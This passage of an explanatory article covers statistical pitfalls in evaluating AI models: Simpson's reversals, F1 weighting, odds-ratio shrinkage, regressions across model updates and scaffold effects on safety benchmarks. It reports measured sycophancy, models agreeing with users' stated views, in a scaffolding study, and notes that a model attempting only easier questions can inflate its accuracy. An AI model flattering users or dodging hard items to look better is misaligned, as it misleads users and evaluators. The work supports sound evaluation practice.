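G is safer than H on both kinds of prompt but scores 15 percentage points lower overall, because 80% of G's prompts were hard and only 20% of H's were. On an equal mix, G would lead by 7.5 points, so the difference in mix lowers G's score relative to H's by 22.5 points.

Even unequal weights can't produce a reversal if the models' ranges of subgroup scores don't overlap, because a model's overall score always lies between its worst and best subgroup scores. If G had been safe on 92% of hard prompts, its worst subgroup score would have been higher than H's best, and no mix of prompts could have put H ahead.

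Reversals are probably rare when nothing connects the weights to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which fewer than 3% of random tables showed a reversal. But real data aren't random tables, and some ways of collecting AI results link the mix of prompts to the model.

### How two models come to have different weights

Two models given the same prompts can be scored on different ones if the evaluator discards some responses. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and the evaluator calculates accuracy only over the questions that a model attempts. One model attempts all of them, gets 92% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, and scores 76%. Another attempts all the easy questions but only 100 of the hard ones, and gets 90% and 50% of those right. It scores 83%, although it was less accurate on both kinds of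 question. Counting refusals as a separate outcome, with all 1,000 questions in the denominator, gives easy and hard questions equal weight for both models.

Adaptive tests deliberately weight questions unequally. They give harder questions to a model that is doing well, so a strong model and a weak one may both answer about half of their questions correctly. The raw percentage is then useless for comparing them, and the evaluator needs a score that accounts for difficulty.

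In live traffic, people may save their hardest problems for the model they consider best, which raises that model's failure rate. Ratings and votes are open to the same bias when people choose both the model and whether to vote. A company can avoid this by assigning requests to models at random, since large random samples contain nearly the same mix of requests. But the rated requests can still differ between models if unhappy users of one model leave without rating it.

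Such departures can also distort a trend within one service. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a case from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website where the asker can accept one answer as the best. Across all the data, answers written later in a session were more likely to be accepted, but among sessions of equal length, later answers were less likely to be accepted. People who wrote many answers in a session tended to write better ones, and they wrote a larger share of the later answers. Chatbot logs could mislead in the same way if users abandon conversations that go badly, since late turns would then come mostly from conversations that were going well.

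Lerman proposes a shuffle test for this. In the Stack Exchange case, the test randomly rearranged the time gaps between each person's answers, which changed where sessions began and ended and should have removed any real effect of an answer's position in a session. The upward trend persisted in the pooled shuffled data but largely disappeared when the shuffled data were split by session length, which indicates that the trend came from the mix of people. The test only helps an analyst who already suspects the right variable, because it requires splitting the data by that variable.

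### Scores that are not simple means

The proof above also assumes that a score is a mean over prompts. Accuracy is one, but precision, recall and the F1 score aren't. Consider a filter that flags harmful messages. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (harmful messages flagged) / (harmful messages + flagged messages).

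Two filters can flag different numbers of messages in the same data, so a rate calculated over flagged messages can have a different denominator for each filter. Suppose two filters each screen 1,000 English and 1,000 Spanish messages, with 100 harmful messages in each language.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English: flagged (truly harmful) | 100 (92) | 100 (90) |
| English F1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
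| Spanish: flagged (truly harmful) | 340 (80) | 20 (20) |
| Spanish F1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Overall F1 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Filter 1 has the higher F1 in both languages but the lower F1 overall, a complete Simpson's reversal on the same data. The overall F1 is an average of the two language scores, each weighted by the number of harmful messages plus the number the filter flags. Filter 1 flags so many Spanish messages that its poor Spanish score gets more than two thirds of the weight, whereas filter 2's gets three eighths. Weighting the two languages equally would put filter 1 ahead, 0.64 to 0.62.

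Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, study a related problem, in which a score for a whole dataset differs from the average of the same score over single examples. They show that this does not happen with accuracy but generally does with precision, recall, F1 and BLEU, a measure of translation quality. For yes-or-no tasks, averaging F1 over single examples gives almost exactly the accuracy, so a developer who trains a model on that average to improve F1 is improving accuracy instead. Their study concerns training, but an evaluator who averages F1 over small batches of prompts could make the same mistake.

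### When the ranking depends on the traffic mix

Full reversals need special conditions, but there is a more ordinary way for weights to decide a comparison. Often neither model is better everywhere. Suppose model J answers 99% of ordinary prompts and 70% of medical prompts acceptably, while model K manages 97% and 90%. If medical prompts make up a share m of the total, the scores in percent are

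J = 99 − 29m and K = 97 − 7m.

The two are equal when 22m = 2, which gives m = 1/11, or about 9%. J is better below that share and K is better above it.

| Share of medical prompts | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| 60% | 81.6% | 92.8% |

A benchmark with 2% medical prompts would recommend J, even to the makers of a health app in which medical questions are 60% of the traffic. There is no paradox here, since each overall score correctly describes its own mix. The general formula for the break-even share is

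break-even share = (J's lead on ordinary prompts) / (J's lead on ordinary prompts + K's lead on medical prompts).

The break-even share is sensitive to small errors in the scores on ordinary prompts. If J's true lead on those prompts were one point instead of two, the share would fall from 9% to just under 5%. If the lead were three points, the share would rise to 13%. An app with 10% medical questions is within that range, so the evaluator couldn't say confidently which model suits it better.

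Weights can represent harm as well as frequency. If a failure on a medical prompt is five times as bad as an ordinary one, K's lead of 20 points counts as 100, and the break-even share falls to about 2%. If a developer publishes the score for each subgroup, as some laws may require, users can apply their own weights. But reweighting by topic assumes that medical prompts in real use are about as difficult as those in the benchmark. If the benchmark contains exam questions and the users are frightened parents describing symptoms, reweighting won't correct the difference in difficulty.

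### Rebalancing real benchmarks

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much the mix of questions affects scores on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 open models from five families. For each model, they grouped the questions into subdomains by how similar the model's predictions on them were, and calculated its accuracy in each subdomain. They summarized the results in a measure called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1.

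To calculate Harmony, each subdomain starts with its share of the questions, wᵢ. The method multiplies this by exp(−(dᵢ/b)²), where dᵢ is the distance between the subdomain's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and b is a scale based on how spread out the accuracies are. Subdomains far from the average therefore shrink. After rescaling so that the resulting shares s₁ to s_c add up to one, with c the number of subdomains,

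Harmony = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + … + s_c log s_c) / log c.

This is the entropy of the shares, and it equals 1 when all of them are the same size.

The researchers then removed questions that were very similar to others, cutting between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with larger cuts where Harmony was low. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony, such as the medical test PubMedQA. The pattern persisted when the researchers cut the same fraction from every benchmark, so the larger cuts alone don't explain it. The experiment shows that some published scores depend heavily on how many near-duplicates a benchmark contains. It doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate, because nobody established what the right mix of questions would be.

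Harmony is an imperfect guide to whether an average is representative. Suppose a model has the same accuracy in two subdomains, one with 90% of the questions and the other with 10%. The average equals the accuracy in each, yet Harmony is only 0.47. If the subdomains are of equal size and the model scores 50% in one and 90% in the other, the average of 70% is 20 points off for both, yet Harmony is 1. These cases show why Harmony can't replace subdomain scores, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues present it as a complement to them.

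Their subdomain scores also show how often rankings change. On college biology questions, the larger Qwen3 models did at least as well as the smaller ones in every subdomain, with one exception. On college physics, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one overall, 69.6% to 58.8%, but lost to it in special relativity (57.1% to 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). The percentages imply that the test had 102 questions, with 14 on relativity and 6 on electromagnetism. The smaller model therefore led by two questions in relativity and one in electromagnetism, which could easily be chance. Even if those leads reflect a real difference, the break-even formula shows that the smaller model would score higher overall only if the two topics made up more than 53% of the test, and they make up about 20%.

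### A gain in fairness that hid a loss

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) report a result that they link to Simpson's paradox. They trained three small open models to show less gender bias and checked whether the training affected other kinds of bias. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people who differ in an attribute such as age or religion. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct answer is "Not answerable". The other version adds facts about the teachers that determine the answer.

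With both versions pooled, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. Splitting the results showed that all three models became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

| Physical appearance | Ambiguous | Settled by the facts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
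| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Llama also lost accuracy on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation, but the other two models showed no statistically significant loss on either.

Accuracy fell in one version and rose more in the other, so the pooled gain is an ordinary average of opposite effects that partly cancel. It isn't Simpson's paradox, which would require accuracy to fall in both versions and rise in the pool, or the reverse. The weights did change slightly, because Paraschou and colleagues left out answers in the wrong format and Mistral gave fewer of those after training. With equal weights for the two versions before and after training, Mistral's pooled gain would have been 7.1 points instead of 6.5, so the missing answers don't explain the result.

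The loss still matters, and how much depends on the mix of questions. BBQ contains equal numbers of the two versions, but users may often ask questions that the available facts can't settle. By the break-even calculation, the training would reduce overall accuracy on physical appearance if ambiguous questions made up more than about 59% of the total for Llama, 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen.

It is less certain that the models became more prejudiced. Accuracy on an ambiguous question falls whenever a model names a person, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. A model that had only become more willing to name someone would do worse on ambiguous questions and better on the others, which is the pattern in the table. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator would have to count how many of the new wrong answers fit a stereotype.

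## Average effects and prompt-specific effects

When a developer retrains a model or changes its instructions, an evaluator can describe the effect in two ways. The population-averaged effect compares the average failure rate over all prompts before and after the change. A prompt-specific effect compares one prompt's failure probability before and after. The statisticians Scott Zeger, Kung-Yee Liang and Paul Albert drew this distinction in 1988 for studies that measure the same people several times. They called the effect on one person subject-specific, and here the subjects are prompts. Many statisticians instead say "marginal" for an effect on an average and "conditional" for an effect with the subject, or some of the subject's features, held fixed.

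Whether the average effect or the prompt-specific effects matter depends on the decision. A company that wants to forecast how many harmful answers its chatbot will give next month needs the average effect, but a business whose software sends a model the same few prompts every day needs the effects on those prompts.

An average effect can mislead about individual prompts even if every prompt responds in the same way, because some measures of effect shrink when applied to averages. It can also mislead when a change helps some prompts and harms others, because the effects cancel.

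### Why odds ratios shrink

An odds ratio compares the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in two situations. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* gives the sociological example of dividing the odds that graduates' children finish college by the odds for other children. This ratio is a population-averaged effect because it compares whole groups.

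Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one prompt and 10% of the time on another, and a fix divides the odds of failure by nine on both.

| | Before | After | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 90% | 50% | −40 points | 0.11 |
| Prompt 2 | 10% | 1.2% | −8.8 points | 0.11 |
| Average | 50% | 25.6% | −24.4 points | 0.34 |

The odds of failure fall to 0.11 of their former value on each prompt, but the odds calculated from the average failure rate fall only to 0.34 of theirs. Confounding can't explain the gap, because the same two prompts count equally before and after. With the same change in odds, a single prompt that failed 50% of the time would drop by 40 points, to 10%. The average also starts at 50%, but it falls less because only prompt 1 drops by 40 points. Prompt 2 starts at 10%, so it can't drop by more than 10 points.

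Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason. The earlier comparison of models G and H was another example, with an odds ratio of 9 on both easy and hard prompts but 5.4 overall. According to *Making apples from oranges*, even in an ideal randomized trial of any size, the odds ratio changes when the analyst adjusts for a baseline characteristic that predicts the outcome, and this change isn't due to sampling error.

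That article describes an extreme case in which a treatment multiplies everyone's odds of an outcome by 10. People's log odds without treatment are spread evenly from −10 to 10, so most people are nearly certain to have the outcome or nearly certain not to. Averaged over everyone, the treatment raises the probability from 50% to 61.5%, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

Other measures avoid this problem. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that the risk ratio, which divides one probability by another, is collapsible. In the table above, the average failure rate falls to 0.51 of its former value, which lies between 0.56 for prompt 1 and 0.12 for prompt 2. Differences in probability are even simpler, because the change in the average equals the average of the changes. The average failure rate falls by 24.4 points, exactly halfway between the falls of 40 and 8.8 points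 for the two prompts.

### How much they shrink

A common model for repeated yes-or-no results gives each prompt its own starting level and assumes that a change has the same effect on all of them:

log odds of failure on prompt i = a + uᵢ + bx.

Here x is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and b is the prompt-specific effect. The term uᵢ, called a random intercept, is how much more failure-prone prompt i is than a typical prompt. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Zeger, Liang and Albert gave an approximation for the population-averaged effect:

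b* ≈ b / √(1 + 0.346σ²).

The more the prompts differ, the larger σ² is and the more the effect shrinks. The next table applies the formula to a fix that divides the odds of failure by nine on every prompt, where a typical prompt fails half the time before the fix.

| σ | Starting failure rates of the middle 95% of prompts | Odds of the average divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 50% | 9 |
| 1 | 12% to 88% | 6.6 |
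| 2 | 2% to 98% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 99.7% | 3.0 |

The approximation is fairly good here. For σ = 2, exact calculation gives 3.9 instead of 4.2.

If failures are rare on every prompt, odds and probabilities are nearly equal and the shrinkage almost disappears. A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee this. Model A from the first section fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and dividing its odds by nine lowers its average failure rate to 0.11%. A model like B that fails 99% of the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest has a similar average, 0.99%, but the same fix lowers the failure rate on the bad prompts only to 91.7%. The average therefore falls only to 0.92%, and the average odds ratio is 0.93.

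In that case, the odds ratio for the average correctly reflects how little users gain from the fix, since the bad prompts still fail eleven times out of twelve. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the fix changed the odds for each prompt less than it did for model A. Reporting the change in probability avoids this problem, because the average of the changes for each prompt equals the change in the average.

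### Gains and losses that cancel

Even an exact average can combine effects of opposite sign. Suppose every prompt either always passes or always fails, and an update lowers the failure rate from 40% to 35%. Those two averages would be the same whether the update made no prompt worse or fixed every old failure and broke about 58% of the prompts that used to pass (35 of every 60).

Software engineers call it a regression when something that used to work stops working, which is different from a regression in statistics. In machine learning, a negative flip is a question that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. Businesses that use a model through its developer's API are exposed to negative flips because they have to switch to a newer version when the developer retires the old one.

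*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured such changes across three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 900 test items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, for 135,000 responses in total.

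An item counted as reliably changed if its accuracy moved by at least 20 percentage points and the move was statistically significant. The significance test was Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of passes and failures, with a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average accuracy | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
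|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

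All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. Depending on the comparison, 54% to 80% of items were practically equivalent before and after, and items that fit none of these categories were inconclusive. The minimum of 20 points is a matter of judgment, but every comparison also had both gains and losses when Xu and Wu set it at 10, 15 or 25.

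These percentages don't apply to benchmarks in general, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which accuracy could still rise or fall for many items. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a popular knowledge test, because only 2 of the 30 items they tried had an accuracy between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. The comparisons also overlap. The comparison between 5.4 and 5.6 Sol uses the same responses as the two smaller steps, so one item can count as a change more than once.

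The loss on IFBench depends partly on what counts as a failure. IFBench has a strict score and a loose one that tolerates small differences in formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A misplaced heading that a person might not notice may break a program that reads the model's output.

### Ruling out chance

Some prompts would flip between pass and fail across two versions even if the model had not changed. If a prompt fails with probability p, two independent responses to it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 2% when p = 0.01 and 50% when p = 0.5. The average of this probability over prompts is twice the within-prompt part of the variance. An evaluator who runs each prompt once on each version will therefore find flips in both directions on any benchmark that includes prompts with uncertain outcomes.

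Xu and Wu tested this explanation with a permutation null, which estimates how many items their method would classify as changed if the upgrade had no effect. For each item, they pooled the 100 responses from the two models, divided them at random into two groups of 50, and reran the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times. In all nine comparisons, the 95th percentile of the share of items classified as changed was 0.0%, whereas the share in the real data was 12% to 24%. Sampling noise therefore does not plausibly explain the gains and losses in the table.

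The permutation test assumes that repeated responses are independent. Xu and Wu collected the three models' responses in separate phases, so a fault lasting through one phase could look like a difference between models. They spread each item's repetitions randomly over each phase, which protects against short faults. Running the same model in two phases would be a more direct check.

With one response from each model, the method could not have detected any of the 457 reliable changes, partly because the difference between one pass and one failure can never be statistically significant under this test. Xu and Wu randomly picked one response per item and model to see what single responses would have suggested.

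| Result with 50 responses | Flip to correct | Flip to incorrect | No flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 120 | 8 | 127 | 255 |
| Reliably worse | 10 | 87 | 105 | 202 |
| Practically equivalent | 25 | 26 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Inconclusive | 66 | 54 | 255 | 375 |

Single responses showed no flip for about half of the reliable changes and a flip in the wrong direction for another 18. About half of the 175 apparent losses were reliable losses. So a list of flips from single responses is a reasonable place to start looking for regressions, but an evaluator would need to ask those questions again before acting on it.

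Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) had found a similar pattern in smaller open models. Cacioli gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to two pairs of models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3). The study then computed a reliable change index for each question, which is the change in accuracy divided by the typical error of such a change, and counted values beyond 1.96 in either direction as reliable changes. By Xu and Wu's account, accuracy changed reliably on 21% to 28% of questions. Comparing single responses missed 42% of those changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

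### Predicting which prompts get worse

Generating fifty responses per prompt takes a lot of computation, so a warning sign that requires less would be useful. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a sign across six updates of open models, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They tested measures of each model's confidence and of how much the two versions' probabilities or internal states differed.

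Sheng and Lu tested whether regressions, the questions that the old model got right and the new model got wrong, tend to be questions the old model was unsure about. Their score is the chance that the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen regression than on a randomly chosen question that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For five updates between similar models, the scores were 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on the programming test HumanEval. The HumanEval figures are imprecise because each update had just 10 to 17 regressions.

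The new model's own confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro among questions the old model had answered correctly. Users often can't identify those questions in advance, and over all questions the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't regressions. For harder mathematics and for programming, the change in the probabilities of the written answer more often added useful information, although no signal was best for every update.

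Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This caught up to 40% of the regressions in the three cases they describe, but only one case showed a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points. The old model answers some of the returned requests worse than the new model does.

They used one response per model under greedy decoding (temperature zero), which can make a small change in probability look like a large one. If the probability of the correct option on a multiple-choice question falls from 51% to 49% and a wrong option overtakes it, the model goes from always passing to always failing. The greedy answer does change, but a user who samples answers from the model's probabilities would barely notice the difference. This effect of greedy decoding may also help explain why answers to low-confidence questions flip so often on multiple-choice tests.

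### Rewriting the instructions

Changing a prompt's instructions can correct some answers and make others wrong, even when the model stays the same. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the instructions for two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and compared the results on test questions that GPT-5 had not seen. They counted recoveries (wrong answers that became right), regressions (right answers that became wrong), and churn (the sum of the two).

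| Test | Model | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, 49 questions | GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay, 49 questions | GPT-4.1 mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| MMLU, 393 questions | GPT-4o mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| Privacy, 38 requests | GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |

On the hearsay test, in which the model decides whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, the net change was one answer for each model, but 13 answers changed for one model and 17 for the other. On the privacy test, by contrast, all ten changes were improvements, so the average hid nothing. Churn was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, that ratio is a poor summary because it becomes very large when the net change is close to zero.

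Mitra and Mahmud collected one response per question, so some of the churn must be noise. As a rough measure of that noise, they ran GPT-4o mini on the instruction-following test twice with identical instructions, and 1 of 42 results changed. After GPT-5 rewrote the instructions, 10 changed, so most of the churn on that test probably came from the new instructions. They did not report the same check for the hearsay test, which had the most striking figures.

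When GPT-5 was told which answers its previous rewrite had fixed and broken, average churn on the 25 hearsay questions used for feedback fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, with almost the same net gain. Accuracy on the test questions fell by more than five points with or without this information.

Older models behaved similarly. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner on detecting toxic comments, in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong.

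### Opposite effects in different models

Effects can also cancel between models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into several steps or calls. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and gave 2,617 test cases to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
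- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer each separately. A final call sees the original question and combines the answers.

The test cases came from four benchmarks. BBQ, described earlier, tests for social bias. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The last benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In each question, the user describes their own views and then asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it chooses the answer that doesn't cater to those views.

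This design produced 62,808 responses, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded responses, 2,000 were answers to the sycophancy questions that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

Pooled over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe, compared with 75.1% of responses with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. On sycophancy alone, map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference.

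| Non-sycophantic answers | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The pooled gain of 0.4 points is an average over five models, including Opus, which fell 16.8 points, and Llama, which rose 18.8. Because the average is over models rather than prompts, the remedy is to report each model separately. The average is of little use to a developer choosing one model to deploy.

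The pooled figure also changed when Gringras corrected the data. Gringras had reported in a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that all three scaffolds improved the sycophancy average by 2.1 to 2.5 points. That average included answers from the wrong Gemini model. Removing them eliminated most of the apparent gain from map-reduce but did not change the results for Opus and Llama.

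Each model's change is itself an average over about 500 prompts. Gringras compared the direct and map-reduce answers to the same question from the same model in 2,473 cases. In 336 cases the answer changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic, and in 330 it changed the other way. More than a quarter of the answers changed, but the number of non-sycophantic answers rose by only six. Gringras collected a single answer under each condition, so an unknown share of these changes is noise, although most of the models ran at temperature zero.

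Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that models wrote during map-reduce. When these questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus mentioned such details in 50.4% of cases and Llama in 25.8%, which fits their opposite results. But DeepSeek mentioned them even more often than Opus and lost only 4.2 points. The analysis also groups results by what the model wrote rather than by a feature of the prompt, so it can't establish the cause.

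### What the scaffold changed

Map-reduce affected the four benchmarks differently. It lowered scores by about 19 points on TruthfulQA and 8 on BBQ, but raised them by about 7 on the refusal test. The overall fall of 7.3 points therefore depends on how many questions came from each benchmark.

Missing information may explain part of that fall. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed on the smaller questions. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama.

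Question format mattered even without map-reduce. On 70 matched sycophancy questions, the models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time when choosing from options and 53.3% when writing freely. GPT-5.2 did best with options and Opus without them. Gringras graded the two formats by different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

Within a single benchmark, BBQ, the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions without enough information to answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions with enough information. The critic apparently made models less likely to name a person, which helps only when "unknown" is the right answer. The training against gender bias described earlier had the reverse pattern.

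Gringras's figures also show an odds ratio shrinking toward 1 when results are pooled. The logistic regression, which holds the model and benchmark fixed, gives an odds ratio of 0.64 for a safe response under map-reduce. The pooled rates of 75.9% and 68.6% give about 0.69, which makes the effect look weaker. The gap is small because benchmark and model explain only a modest part of the variation in results. The change of 7.3 percentage points doesn't need to be adjusted for model and benchmark.

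Gringras built the study's software with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### The reliability of a combined score

Since the results varied so much by benchmark, Gringras estimated how reliably an average over all four benchmarks distinguishes between models. The estimate uses a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in models' combined scores that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study.

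The coefficient was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.879), which implies that lasting differences between models account for about a quarter of the variance in their combined scores. On this estimate, those differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 5.2 for the combined scores. The rest of the variance arises mainly because different benchmarks favour different models. Even if the models were equally safe on average, their combined scores would still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

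The interval is wide because only five models had complete results, and the combined score could be anywhere from useless to quite good. In the February post, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000 and concluded that no combined safety score had any measurable reliability. The revised analysis supports only the weaker conclusion that these data don't justify basing a deployment decision on a single number. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included, and rises to 0.58 when sycophancy is left out.

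## Averaged curves and individual curves

An averaged curve plots a group's mean result at each point in a sequence, such as each trial of an experiment. Its shape can differ from that of every individual curve in the group. Psychologists encountered this problem when they studied whether people and animals learn gradually or suddenly. AI evaluators encounter it when they average over prompts to see how a failure rate changes with repeated attempts, longer conversations or more training.

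### Sudden learners and smooth averages

A textbook chapter, *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, simulates 100 learners over 120 trials. Each learner guesses with 50% accuracy until a moment of insight, then improves quickly along a straight line. The moment of insight varies a great deal between learners, but the speed of improvement varies only a little. The averaged curve rises smoothly from the first trial, although no learner improves that way. The simulation imitates an experiment published in 1953 by the psychologist Keith Hayes, in which rats learned to distinguish levels of brightness. The simulated results are almost identical to those of the real rats.

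Murray Sidman warned in 1952 that a group's curve can have a different form from its members' curves. *Slow or sudden*, a review of the neuroscience of learning, traces complaints about averaging back to the 1930s and argues that group averages obscure how rapidly many animals go from novice to expert. Inferring individual learning from group averages still causes problems. When an experimenter keeps repeating one list among many others, people's average recall of it gradually improves, which is called the Hebb repetition effect. *Revisiting Hebb* points out that this doesn't guarantee gradual learning in any one person.

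Hayes's remedy was the backward learning curve, which lines learners up at the trial where each one mastered the task. If learning is sudden, the jumps coincide and the average shows a jump. But this method can also create a jump when learning is gradual. If mastery means ten correct answers in a row, the trial just before the run must have been an error, even for someone who was improving slowly. A researcher therefore has to compare the backward curve with one from simulated gradual learners.

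### Which shapes survive averaging

In 1956 William Estes worked out when an averaged curve keeps the form of the individual curves. His rule, which *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* quotes, is that each parameter must stand alone or multiply a quantity that depends only on the independent variable, such as the number of trials. Suppose each person's score after x trials is

y = a + bx + cx²,

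with different values of a, b and c for each person. The average over people is (mean of a) + (mean of b)x + (mean of c)x², which is another curve of the same kind. The logarithmic curve y = a log x survives averaging for the same reason.

Averaging exponential curves of the form y = a + be^(−cx) with different values of c doesn't produce another curve of that form, because c sits inside the exponent. Suppose one learner's error rate halves with every session while another's falls by 5%, and both start at 100%. The average falls by 27.5% in the first session. By the eleventh session, the fast learner makes almost no errors, so the average mostly reflects the slow learner and falls by only 5.1%. The average's percentage decline shrinks even though each learner's stays constant.

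Estes's rule requires the researcher to know the form of the individual curves, which is often what is in dispute. The rule also can't be used to recover the individual curves from their average. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a study of how people and animals learn categories, Estes warned that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. When people learn categories, they may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the average at each stage mixes those who have found the rule with those who haven't.

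Other ways of averaging preserve some shapes. The geometric mean of several exponentials is exponential, because taking logarithms turns each curve into a straight line. For response times, researchers sometimes use Vincent averaging, which calculates the same percentiles for each person and averages each percentile across people.

Fitting a curve to each person separately avoids the distortion, but each fit then uses fewer and noisier data. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) examines this trade-off and treats both choices as risky. The textbook chapter recommends testing for differences between people first, and advises against fitting the average if the tests find any.

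### The power law of practice

The best-known dispute over averaged curves concerns how people speed up with practice. Under an exponential law, the time above some minimum shrinks by the same fraction with every trial. Under a power law, it shrinks by the same fraction each time the amount of practice doubles, so each trial brings a smaller proportional improvement than the last. For decades psychologists regarded the power law as well established, and some built theories of memory and skill to explain it.

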